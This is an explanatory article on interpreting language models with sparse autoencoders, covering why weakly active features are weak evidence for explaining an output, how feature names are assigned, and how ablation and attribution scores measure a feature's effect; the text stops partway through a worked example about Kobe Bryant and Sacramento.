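# Weakly Active Internal Features as Explanations of a Neural Network's Output

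## Features, activation strength and what an explanation claims

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation, one piece at a time. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain that output from the computation inside the network. One of its common tools lists the concepts, or features, that appear to be active inside the network while it works. These lists are long. Many of the features are only weakly active, and many represent things that don't appear in the answer. The list alone does not support the claim that a weakly active feature is the reason for the answer.

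### From tokens to a logit margin

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already there at one position. The running vector at each token is the residual stream, a description that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes it as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer ℓ is

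h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ is the vector that the token started with. So the stream is a running total, and like any total it does not show its parts. Nothing in the vector marks which portion stands for which concept.

After the last layer the network multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Add 3 to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. Only differences count, and for two candidate tokens a and b the relation is simple:

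log(p_a / p_b) = logit_a − logit_b

The right-hand side is the logit margin. The two tokens are equally likely when the margin is 0, and token a is about 7.4 times as likely as b when it is 2.

Researchers usually explain a margin, the difference between two tokens' logits, rather than a single score. A token's logit can rise without the token becoming more likely if the logits of its rivals rise too. A probability combines the effects of all the rivals, and once it is close to 1 it hardly changes, even when the logits do. Explaining a margin means explaining why one token scores higher than a particular rival. Someone has to choose that rival, and a different choice can require a different explanation.

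### How a sparse autoencoder splits the stream

Single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts, because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space, with the directions overlapping a little. If that is right, finding the concepts means recovering those directions.

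A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train for this purpose. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For a residual-stream vector x, the SAE first computes an activation for each feature i:

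fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder, the SAE's first layer. The product eᵢ · x measures how far x points along that row, the bias bᵢ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The second layer, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

with c a constant vector. The rebuilt vector never matches the original perfectly, so the full accounting is

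x = x̂ + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error.

Training minimises the squared size of ε plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty keeps the list of active features short, but it also makes the reconstruction less accurate. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features on average were active on a given token, out of the millions available. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35 per cent in ε, which the features don't account for. Even a complete list of active features therefore leaves out part of the model's activity at that token.

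Raw values of fᵢ are of little use for comparing features, because an SAE could halve fᵢ and double the length of dᵢ without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues therefore report fᵢ multiplied by the length of dᵢ. This product is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and it puts all the features of one SAE on a common scale.

A feature counts as active if its activation is above zero. ReLU sets negative values to zero but, as Shu and colleagues point out, does not necessarily remove small positive ones. Some later designs set a threshold for each feature or keep only the k largest activations, so the same text can produce a different set of weakly active features.

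Authors use the word "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature's activation to be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" its concept. Templeton and colleagues apply the word to any unit in the SAE's wide layer. The looser usage is more convenient for discussing weak activations because it leaves open whether the feature has any effect, which is the point in dispute.

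### Where the names come from

Training an SAE produces numbered units. A person or another language model then names each unit by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with passages from the 20 texts that activate each one most. They drew these texts from two large public collections. Neither contained any of the formatted user-and-assistant dialogue on which Claude's developers had fine-tuned it.

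A feature's name therefore describes the top of its activation range. When the feature activates at a twentieth of its maximum, its label was written for much stronger cases. The label may still fit, or fit only loosely. Templeton and colleagues found that features become less specific as their activation falls.

A feature's name also describes what the feature responds to, which is not the same as what it does. A unit might activate at every mention of bridges while nothing later in the network uses it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge in their notes on method that a feature could respond consistently to something and still "have no function", which is why they used steering alongside the example texts.

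### Weak compared with what?

A feature can be "weakly active" relative to its own maximum or relative to the other features active on the same prompt. Suppose feature A has reached 40 on its strongest text, feature B has never exceeded 5, and both have an activation of 4 on the current prompt. Relative to its own maximum, A is weak (10 per cent) and B is strong (80 per cent), yet both add a vector of length 4 to the stream. Relative to the other features, both are weak if the leading ones are at 30, but they are the two strongest if no other feature exceeds 3.

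Comparing a feature's activation with its own maximum mostly helps to judge whether the feature's name fits, since the name came from texts near that maximum. But the maximum is only the highest value in the sample of text the researchers ran, so one unusual passage can make every ordinary activation look weak. Comparing the activation with those of other features on the same prompt shows how much of the reconstructed stream the feature makes up. Templeton and colleagues use both comparisons, stating their steering strengths as multiples of a feature's own maximum and elsewhere ranking the features on a prompt by how active they are.

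Neither comparison measures a feature's effect on the output. How far a feature moves a logit margin depends on both its activation and how sensitive the margin is to its direction, and attribution scores multiply the two. A long feature vector can therefore move the margin less than a short one if the margin is much less sensitive to its direction.

### Unspoken, or without effect?

The claim that a feature "never reached the output" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the feature is active inside the model but not stated in the model's text, or that altering the feature leaves the measured output unchanged.

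A feature can have a large effect on a model's output even when the output does not mention what the feature represents. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and examined the margin between "sad" and "happy" as the next word. Two features had the largest effect on that margin. One was a feature for sadness and grief, active on the words "John feels". The other, active from the word "alone" onwards, responds to people who express a need for time to themselves, which the completion "sad" does not mention.

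Conversely, an answer may explicitly mention a concept even though the feature for that concept has no effect on the answer, for instance because several other features carry the same information.

A claim that a feature has no effect must also specify which output was measured. Altering a feature might leave the margin between "sad" and "happy" unchanged but still change the sentence after next, and a researcher who measured only the margin would miss this. So a feature's absence from the model's text is not evidence that the model withheld something or that the feature had no effect. Determining whether it had an effect requires an experiment.

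### The basic methods

*Ablation* removes a feature or a larger component during a run by setting it to zero or to an average value. The researcher then measures how much the output differs from that of the undisturbed run.

*Activation patching* copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The change in the output shows how much that value contributes to the difference between the two runs.

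*Steering* adds a feature to the stream, or sets it to a chosen strength, and then runs the rest of the network. That strength is often far outside the feature's normal range. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's observed maximum.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, meaning that the activity contains information about it, whether or not the network uses that information.

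Papers do not use the names of these methods consistently. Barez and colleagues, for example, count replacing an activation with zero or an average as a kind of activation patching, so the method's name does not always identify the replacement value. Interventions also differ in where they are applied. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, ablation set a feature to zero at a single token position, while steering held it at a chosen value at every position. Ablation is therefore more useful for finding out what a weak activation on one word was doing.

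### Four steps from a faint reading to an explanation

"The model answered a because feature F was weakly active" packs several claims together. Taken in order, they are:

1. The reading is real. The activation reflects something in the network's activity and is not an accident of how the SAE divides that activity up.
2. The name fits at this strength, and not only on the texts that activate the feature most.
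3. The feature affects the output.
4. The effect accounts for this answer rather than a rival one.

John's prompt can show how an explanation passes one step and fails the next. Suppose the SAE also lists a feature labelled "mourning a death" on the word "feels", at 3 per cent of the feature's maximum. (This feature and the numbers below are invented.) Someone proposes that the model answered "sad" because it was considering the possibility that John is bereaved.

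The faint mourning reading may only repeat the sadness reading under a second label, because directions in the residual stream overlap. If the encoder row for mourning lies close to the direction for sadness, any strongly sad passage will produce a small positive score for mourning. A researcher could check this with other, equally sad prompts. If those leave the mourning feature at zero, the reading on John's prompt does seem to track something particular to that prompt.

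The name "mourning" may not fit the feature when it is weakly active. The texts at the top of the feature's range are obituaries and funeral scenes, but the texts at 3 per cent might be about guests who leave a party early or people who ask for an evening off. In that case, the feature is picking up John's wish to withdraw from company, and the word "mourning" describes only the texts at the top of the range. The explanation would then be wrong even if the feature had a large effect. Ablation would not reveal the mistake, because setting a feature to zero tests the effect of its direction, whatever its label.

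Suppose instead that the low-end texts really are about bereavement. The researcher sets the feature to zero on "feels" and no logit changes. The model does weakly represent mourning, and the feature's name is correct, but the feature has no effect on the prediction of the next word. Many readers of a feature list would have accepted the explanation before this test, because the feature was active and well named.

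Finally, suppose that the ablation does change something:

| Next token | Logit | Logit with the feature set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sad | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| happy | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| like | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Removing the feature reduces the margin of "sad" over "like" from 1.0 to 0.2, so "sad" goes from 2.7 times as likely as "like" to only 1.2 times as likely. The margin of "sad" over "happy" stays at 2.0. The feature pushes the sentence towards any emotion word and away from a continuation such as "like going home". It is a fair explanation of why the model named an emotion, but it doesn't explain why the model chose "sad" over "happy".

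Templeton and colleagues found something similar with a real prompt, which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Depending on which rival token they chose, their methods could pick out features related to trivia questions or geographical locations in general. They suspect that such features steer the model towards naming a city rather than rephrasing the sentence or saying something empty. If so, those features affected the output without being a reason for the model's choice of city.

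The sign and size of the change matter too. If removing the mourning feature had raised the margin of "sad" over "happy" from 2.0 to 2.3, the feature would have been weakening the preference for "sad" that it was supposed to explain. If removing it had lowered the margin to 1.9, the feature would belong in the explanation, but nearly all of that preference would remain without it.

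## How weak activations arise and whether the feature's name still fits

The "mourning" feature's reading on John's prompt was only 3 per cent of its maximum. Before measuring the effect of this reading, we need to know whether it reflected something in the network's activity and whether the label fit at that level. Both are hard to determine because quite different states of the network can produce the same small number.

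### What can produce a low reading

The simplest cause of a weak activation is that the text only hints at the feature's concept. If a text suggests bereavement without confirming it, the network may represent the possibility weakly. A feature may also activate weakly on something related to its concept. Templeton and colleagues noticed that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge appeared to activate weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Such an activation still carries information about the text, but the feature's label is slightly inaccurate.

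A low reading can also come from a concept that has nothing to do with the label, because directions in the stream overlap. Take a feature whose encoder row has length 1 and whose bias is −1. Each concept in the stream adds its strength times its overlap with that row, where the overlap is the dot product of the row and the concept's direction. The feature's own concept has an overlap of 1. Now suppose that this concept is absent, but that a different one, with an overlap of 0.15, is present at strength 10. The activation is

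ReLU(10 × 0.15 − 1) = 0.5

If the feature's own concept is the only one present, at strength 1.5, the activation is

ReLU(1.5 × 1 − 1) = 0.5

Nobody can tell from the 0.5 which of these happened. Other combinations give the same reading, and some hide the concept altogether:

| Present in the stream | Sum before the bias | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different concept at 10, overlap 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
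| The feature's own concept at 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Three different concepts at 5, overlap 0.1 each | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Its own concept at 2.4 and a different one at 10, overlap −0.15 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the last row the feature's own concept is stronger than in the second, yet the SAE does not list the feature at all.

More prompts can help distinguish spillover from a faint concept. Spillover from a single other concept should grow by 0.15 for every unit increase in that concept and vanish once that concept falls below about 6.7, whatever the text says about the feature's own concept. But the researcher has only the SAE's estimates of these strengths, and the feature for the other concept may also be affected by spillover.

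Finally, the SAE may have mixed two concepts that the network represents separately. Training can tilt an encoder row towards both concepts. The arithmetic is then the same as in the overlap example, but the mixing occurs only in the SAE. When the network's own directions overlap, a later layer that reads along the feature's direction picks up the same spillover, which could then affect the answer even though the labelled concept is absent.

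### How well the name fits at different strengths

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, were able to check one name almost mechanically. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the MLP of a one-layer transformer and found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic characters occupy their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that numbers characters, so a program can score how likely a token is to belong to the script. The share of Arabic tokens depends heavily on how active the feature is:

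| Tokens | Share in Arabic script |
| --- | --- |
| All training tokens | 0.13% |
| All tokens on which the feature is active | 81% |
| Tokens on which it is barely active | 25% |
| Tokens with an activation above 5 | 98% |

When the Arabic script feature is barely active, its name fits only 25 per cent of tokens. That is still almost 200 times the base rate, so a weak activation means the token is much more likely than usual to be Arabic, though it probably isn't.

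A feature can appear to fit its name less well at low activations partly because the test of fit makes errors. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, using an automatic test that accepted only strings of A, T, C and G. All ten of their random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations the test and the feature often gave different results, but in the examples of this that the researchers checked, the feature had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. The test had failed on details such as the space in "TGG AGT".

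Some of the decline in specificity also depends on the training run. A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, had a very similar Arabic feature. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the second feature was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. If weak activations reflected only the text and the concept, the two features should have agreed in that range as well.

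In a wider sample, a blinded annotator scored 412 slices of the activation range across 162 features and neurons. The upper slices fitted the proposed interpretations better than the lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature may lie at a slight angle to the direction they wanted the SAE to learn. For example, if an encoder row tilts by 9 degrees from the intended concept towards an unrelated concept at right angles to it, the row keeps 99 per cent of its response to the intended concept and gains an overlap of about 0.16 with the unrelated one. This error would go unnoticed on texts full of the intended concept, but it accounts for the whole response on texts without it.

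More abstract concepts have no Unicode block to check against, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well descriptions of Claude 3 Sonnet's features matched the text that activated them, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure). The strong activations all matched their descriptions closely, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were straightforward to interpret, so an ordinary feature's activations may well match its description less closely.

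*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives several possible reasons why features are less specific at lower activations, without choosing between them. The model may use activation strength to express confidence that a concept is present. The feature may be strongest for central examples and weaker for related ideas. The SAE may have failed to separate features cleanly, or features that are not quite at right angles may interfere with one another inside Sonnet itself. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mostly at low activations. The meaning of a faint "mourning" activation depends on which explanation applies. If strength expresses confidence, the activation means something like "John may be bereaved" and the label is correct. If strength is lower for related ideas, the label needs to be broader. If the SAE is imprecise, the activation is weak evidence about John.

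Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to be "not especially meaningful", though they do not say at what level "very weak" begins. They support this expectation by noting that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. They also report that weak activations often keep some link to the feature's name. For example, the transit feature is weakly active on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Perhaps the link is the idea of passing through something, but a reader who already knows the name can find a similar link for a great many texts.

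Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem with a test that uses no names. Each trial shows four texts from the same tenth of a feature's activation distribution and a fifth on which the feature is inactive. The judge has to pick the odd one out, so guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. They ran the test on SAEs for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. People were right in 65 per cent of trials across 56 features, and in 78 per cent when the texts came from the highest activations. A language model judge did up to 20 per cent worse on the weakest tenth than on the strongest, but still clearly better than chance. For the most interpretable features, its accuracy stayed above 75 per cent even in the lower tenths, which shows that the weak activations of these features have something in common.

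Texts that activate a feature weakly need not share what the strongly activating texts have in common. In a second version of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but the odd one out came from a different tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. If strength made no difference to meaning, the language model Llama 3.1 70B should have picked it out about 20 per cent of the time. It found a weakest-tenth text among four strongest-tenth texts 51 per cent of the time, but a strong text among four weak ones only about 13 per cent of the time. A plausible explanation is that strong examples resemble one another closely, while weak ones vary so much that a strong one does not stand out. These SAEs kept only the 32 largest activations at each token, so even the weakest tenth excludes anything smaller. The weakest activations of a plain ReLU SAE, which has no such limit, could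 have even less in common with the strong ones.

### Which texts go into the name

How far down the activation range a feature's name still fits depends partly on which texts the person or model writing it has seen. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) details the procedure used by SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. The procedure gives the naming model ten passages around a feature's highest peaks and five more sampled in proportion to activation, so a passage at 60 per cent of the maximum is 20 times as likely to be sampled as one at 3 per cent. It then tests the name on a second set of two peak passages, two weighted samples and ten random passages. A name can score very well on this test by separating strong activations from ordinary text, even if it does not fit the weak ones.

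Other procedures sample differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how much such choices affect the scores, generated names from only the ten highest-activating sentences. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used 40 examples from different quantiles of the activation distribution. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combined up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and also tested the names across those quarters. Names from the broader samples are more likely to describe a weak activation well, but feature lists often don't show which procedure produced a name.

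Some automatic names are wrong for reasons unrelated to activation strength. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the individual features that best solved each of a large set of classification tasks. Some of these features had incorrect labels, and others seemed unrelated to the meaning of the task.

### The dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates most strongly on references to the bridge, but strong activations are rare. One critic, reading the published distribution, pointed out that the median text on which the feature is active is rated irrelevant to the bridge on the paper's own scale. On this view, the name describes the feature's strongest activations but not its typical ones.

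The critic also thought that the way features were presented hid the problem. The feature browser shows examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, so a reader sees as many texts from the upper intervals, which contain few activations, as from the lower ones, which contain many. The browser does not show how many activations each interval contains. The steering demonstration also set the feature to ten times its maximum, far above its usual range.

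One reply was that activations should be weighted by size, because removing small ones harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. A fair measure would then be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on texts about the bridge. Suppose a feature is active on 100 texts, with an activation of 0.5 on each of the 90 irrelevant ones and 20 on each of the 10 about the bridge. Only 10 per cent of the texts fit the name, but they account for 200 of the 245 units of activation, or 82 per cent. Bricken and colleagues had plotted their Arabic feature in this way and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text.

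Weighting activations by size gives good support for the name as a summary of what the feature contributes over a large body of text, but it doesn't help someone explain one answer by one weak activation, because it plays down weak activations.

The same reply conceded that a name that fits only a feature's strongest activations becomes a problem in a circuit, where features feed into other features. For example, a later feature might add the activations of the bridge feature and a positive-sentiment feature, and become active when the sum exceeds 4. With the bridge feature at 10 and sentiment at 0, the later feature is clearly responding to the bridge. With the bridge feature at 2 and sentiment at 3, it is also active, and a researcher reading the labels would infer a fond mention of the bridge. But at 2 the bridge feature might have been responding to Alcatraz, or to nothing in particular,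 in which case the researcher would have the connections right but misinterpret them.

Weak activations of several features might also together represent something important, such as deception or an error in code, that none of their labels describes. Templeton and colleagues have some evidence against this for code errors. When they set a single code-error feature to a large negative value, Sonnet predicted what the faulty code would have produced without the bug, so one labelled feature had a lot of control over that behaviour. But the experiment covered only one concept and did not test combinations of weak activations.

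The critic's proposed remedy was to treat a feature as inactive, for purposes of interpretation, until it reaches roughly half of its maximum.

### What a threshold removes

JumpReLU SAEs build in a cut-off of this kind, though not necessarily at half of the maximum. They replace the ReLU with a function that has a threshold τ. For a score z, the encoder's result after the bias,

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > τ, and 0 otherwise

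Setting τ = 0.6 removes both of the 0.5 readings in the overlap example without changing readings above the threshold, so a score of 9 stays at 9. Lowering the bias from −1 to −1.6 would also have removed the two weak readings, but it would have reduced the 9 to 8.4.

The threshold removes activations by size, regardless of their cause, so it removes the signal from a faint but real concept along with the weak spillover. Stronger spillover still gets through. If the unrelated concept rises from 10 to 12, the score is 12 × 0.15 − 1 = 0.8, which is above the threshold. A JumpReLU SAE can therefore give a zero when the concept is present, or a low positive reading when it is absent.

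TopK SAEs keep only the k highest scores on each token, so whether a score of 0.5 is kept depends on the other features. It may be kept on one token and dropped on another where at least k other features score higher, even though the network represents the concept just as strongly on both.

The network also still contains whatever the SAE discards. Since x = x̂ + ε, any contribution that drops out of the reconstruction x̂ moves into the error ε, where it has no label. An analyst who applies a threshold gets a shorter list of features but a larger error. Templeton and colleagues' remark about rounding suggests that the error grows only a little, but they were measuring reconstruction rather than the effect on a particular answer.

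It is unclear whether the exact method of suppressing weak activations matters much for how well a feature's name fits. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, summarises an earlier comparison of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs (the last use a separate gate to decide which features are active). The three designs differed little in human ratings or in a test of model-written explanations. But all three suppress weak activations, so the comparison could not show how much suppression itself helps.

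### When the SAE allows too few active features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that training an SAE to activate fewer features, as one might do to avoid weak activations, can damage the features themselves. The paper studies L0, the average number of features that an SAE activates per token. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a short list of active features and an accurate reconstruction.

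The researchers began with artificial data, because checking whether an SAE has learned the right features requires knowing what those features are. The smallest experiment had five concepts, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. Each concept was present 40 per cent of the time, so an average of two were present at once, giving a true L0 of 2. One concept, A, tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions perfectly. Another SAE, started from this correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it, and its features for the other four concepts each took on a component of A. When A instead tended to be absent in the presence of the others, those features took on a negative component of A.

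Because the directions were at right angles, the mixing came from training, not from overlap in the data. An SAE that isn't allowed to activate a separate feature for A every time A occurs can still reconstruct some of A by including a little of it in the features that usually accompany it. In a larger simulation with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The wrong features therefore scored better on the training objective. At an L0 of 5 the mixing affected every feature, while at 18, which is too high, many features were still correct.

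This kind of mixing can create weak activations with misleading names. Suppose "ferry" and "sea" often occur together, and the encoder row for "ferry" has picked up an overlap of 0.2 with "sea". A text with "sea" at strength 8 then activates "ferry" at 8 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.6, and "ferry" appears in the list. The texts that activate it most are still about ferries, so the name looks right.

Real language models come with no list of correct features to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly an SAE's decoder directions line up with arbitrary inputs, which can be done in both simulations and real models. In the simulations, this alignment was lowest around the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small open models. The alignment rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and performance on a benchmark of over 100 classification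 tasks peaked at about the same point. Because many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, they conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse. For real models, this conclusion rests on two indirect measures, and they do not consider the alignment measure a perfect guide. They also suspect that no single L0 suits every feature, since at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

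Removing weak activations after an SAE is trained shortens the list of active features without changing the feature directions. Training with too low an L0, which makes the SAE too sparse, does change the directions, and the features' names then describe mixtures of concepts.

### Features that stay inactive when they should not

Specificity concerns the texts on which a feature is active, while sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active on texts that fit. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without relying on feature names. For each feature, they gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which the feature was active and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the share of new passages on which the feature is active.

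They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the passages were not at fault, they had people compare some of the failed passages with the original texts. The judges rated 79 per cent of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from texts that activate the feature, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate it. So about 6 per cent of these well-named features stay inactive in at least half of the cases where their examples suggest they should activate.

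One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature is active in place of a general one. For example, a "mathematics" feature may stay inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. Bricken and colleagues saw similar gaps in their Arabic feature, which missed the Arabic prefix for "the" in five random examples. Another Arabic feature was active at exactly those places.

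This weakens the check that tests the mourning reading against other, equally sad prompts, because a feature with poor sensitivity can also stay at zero on texts that contain its concept. Some of the zeros may be misses, so the researcher needs to try several close paraphrases of John's prompt before relying heavily on the comparison.

Sensitivity is somewhat lower in larger SAEs. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. At a given size, SAEs that activated more features per token had higher sensitivity, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about excessive sparsity. Tian and colleagues tested only fairly common features that stayed active on shortened passages. They also counted each feature as either active or inactive, so how sensitivity varies with activation strength is still unknown.

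Names may also be worse for the features that drop out most easily. When the meaning of a text becomes more refined, some features disappear and others survive. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports weak evidence that automatic explanations capture the disappearing features somewhat less well than the surviving ones.

### "Reasoning" features that track wording

Even a feature's strongest activations can suggest the wrong name when the concept is abstract. The names in the earlier examples seemed to fit the strongest activations, but Arabic script, DNA and the Golden Gate Bridge are easy to recognise in a text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the strongest activations are misleading for features that researchers would label "reasoning".

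The researchers found candidate features in the usual way, by comparing activations on text with step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary web text. They took the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted into the ordinary text a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature. This raised the activation of between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates, including small increases. In the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, between 23 and 66 per cent of the features had a large increase (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

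For features that passed this test, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed what each might really be detecting and wrote counterexamples in up to ten rounds. A text without reasoning that used the suspected pattern counted if the feature reached more than half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording counted if the activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. None of the 248 features examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of "We are given".

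Strong activation on a text without any reasoning counts more against a feature's name than a paraphrase that switches the feature off. It shows that the name fails even near the top of the feature's range, while the paraphrase may only show poor sensitivity, which Tian and colleagues found in some well-named features too. When Ma and colleagues steered with three of the features, accuracy on two difficult question sets fell or stayed the same, though they do not regard steering as a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning.

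They offer a simplified mathematical account of why an SAE might favour wording over reasoning. Suppose that the correct directions are at right angles and the SAE already knows them. For an amount h along one direction, it chooses the activation z that minimises

(h − z)² + λ|z|

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The best z lies closer to zero than h by λ/2, and it is exactly zero if h is smaller than λ/2 in size. Take λ = 3, and a verbal cue such as "wait" that always lies along one direction with an amount of 6. Its activation is 4.5. Let the reasoning itself also have a length of 6, but spread at random over 36 directions because the same argument can take so many forms. The typical amount along each direction is then about 1, which is below 1.5, and on average less than 5 per cent of the squared length survives. The SAE keeps the cue as one strong feature and deletes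 most of the reasoning as a large number of weak ones.

If this is right, a weakly active "reasoning" feature may reflect only an incidental "wait" in the prompt. The result covers only features that researchers selected by comparing two kinds of text, and Ma and colleagues deliberately define a reasoning feature strictly. They leave open the possibility that some features respond to both wording and aspects of reasoning, and that a network spreads reasoning over many features, none of which would count as a reasoning feature on its own.

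## How much a weakly active feature can change the answer

A weak activation that is real and correctly named may have a large effect on the answer or none. Attribution scores estimate this effect by combining the feature's activation with the margin's sensitivity to the feature's direction.

### The attribution score

Call the residual stream at one token h, and call the logit margin that the remaining layers compute from it m(h). Everything else about the prompt stays fixed. Setting feature i to zero subtracts its vector fᵢdᵢ from the stream, so the feature's exact contribution to the margin is

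m(h) − m(h − fᵢdᵢ)

Measuring this takes a separate run of the network for every active feature at every token, which can add up to thousands of runs for one sentence. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient of the margin, g = ∇m(h). The gradient has one entry for each coordinate of the stream, and each entry gives the rate at which the margin changes with that coordinate. For a small step, the margin changes by about the dot product of g and the step. Here the step is −fᵢdᵢ, so

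m(h − fᵢdᵢ) ≈ m(h) − fᵢ (g · dᵢ)

The amount subtracted on the right is the attribution score:

attributionᵢ = fᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

The dot product g · dᵢ is the margin's sensitivity to the feature, or how much the margin changes per unit of activation. One backward pass, the same calculation used to train networks, gives g at every token. Templeton and colleagues used this score, often to choose which features to ablate. The score is a variant of attribution patching, which compares a feature's activation with its activation on a second prompt instead of with zero.

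A weakly active feature can easily have the higher score. In this invented example, the model prefers its answer to a rival token by a margin of 0.9:

| Feature | Activation | Sensitivity | Attribution | Margin without the feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The model's answer is 2.5 times as likely as the rival token. Feature A is 13 times as active as feature B, but removing A would still leave the answer twice as likely as the rival, while removing B would make the rival more likely than the answer.

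Removing B changes the answer only because the margin is narrow. If the margin had been 4, removing B's contribution of 1.2 would not have changed the top token. A feature with an activation of 1.5 needs a sensitivity above 0.6 to overturn a margin of 0.9, while one with an activation of 20 needs a sensitivity above only 0.045. A weakly active feature can therefore change the answer, but only if the margin is unusually sensitive to the feature's direction or was already narrow.

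The score assumes that the margin changes linearly along the feature's direction. Where the margin curves, the error grows roughly with the square of the activation. Halving a small activation halves the estimated effect but cuts the error to about a quarter, so the estimate should be most accurate for weak activations. Its best-known failure is with saturated attention, where an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. A small change then barely affects the head's attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even though removing a strong feature might redirect the head entirely. Templeton and colleagues point to a refined method, AtP*, that corrects for this. Removing a weak feature is a small change, so the problem should usually matter less for weak features.

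### Kobe Bryant and the capital of California

The clearest published example of important features that rank far down by activation comes from the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Claude 3 Sonnet has to identify the state from the player, then the capital from the state. Templeton and colleagues explained the margin of "Sacramento", the correct answer, over "Albany", Sonnet's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. They ablated each feature active on the prompt and computed its attribution score.

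The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team he played for. The same five had the highest attribution scores, in a slightly different order. California, Los Angeles and the Lakers appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a person would think of them when working out the answer from the prompt.

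A reader who started with the most active features would have taken a long time to find them:

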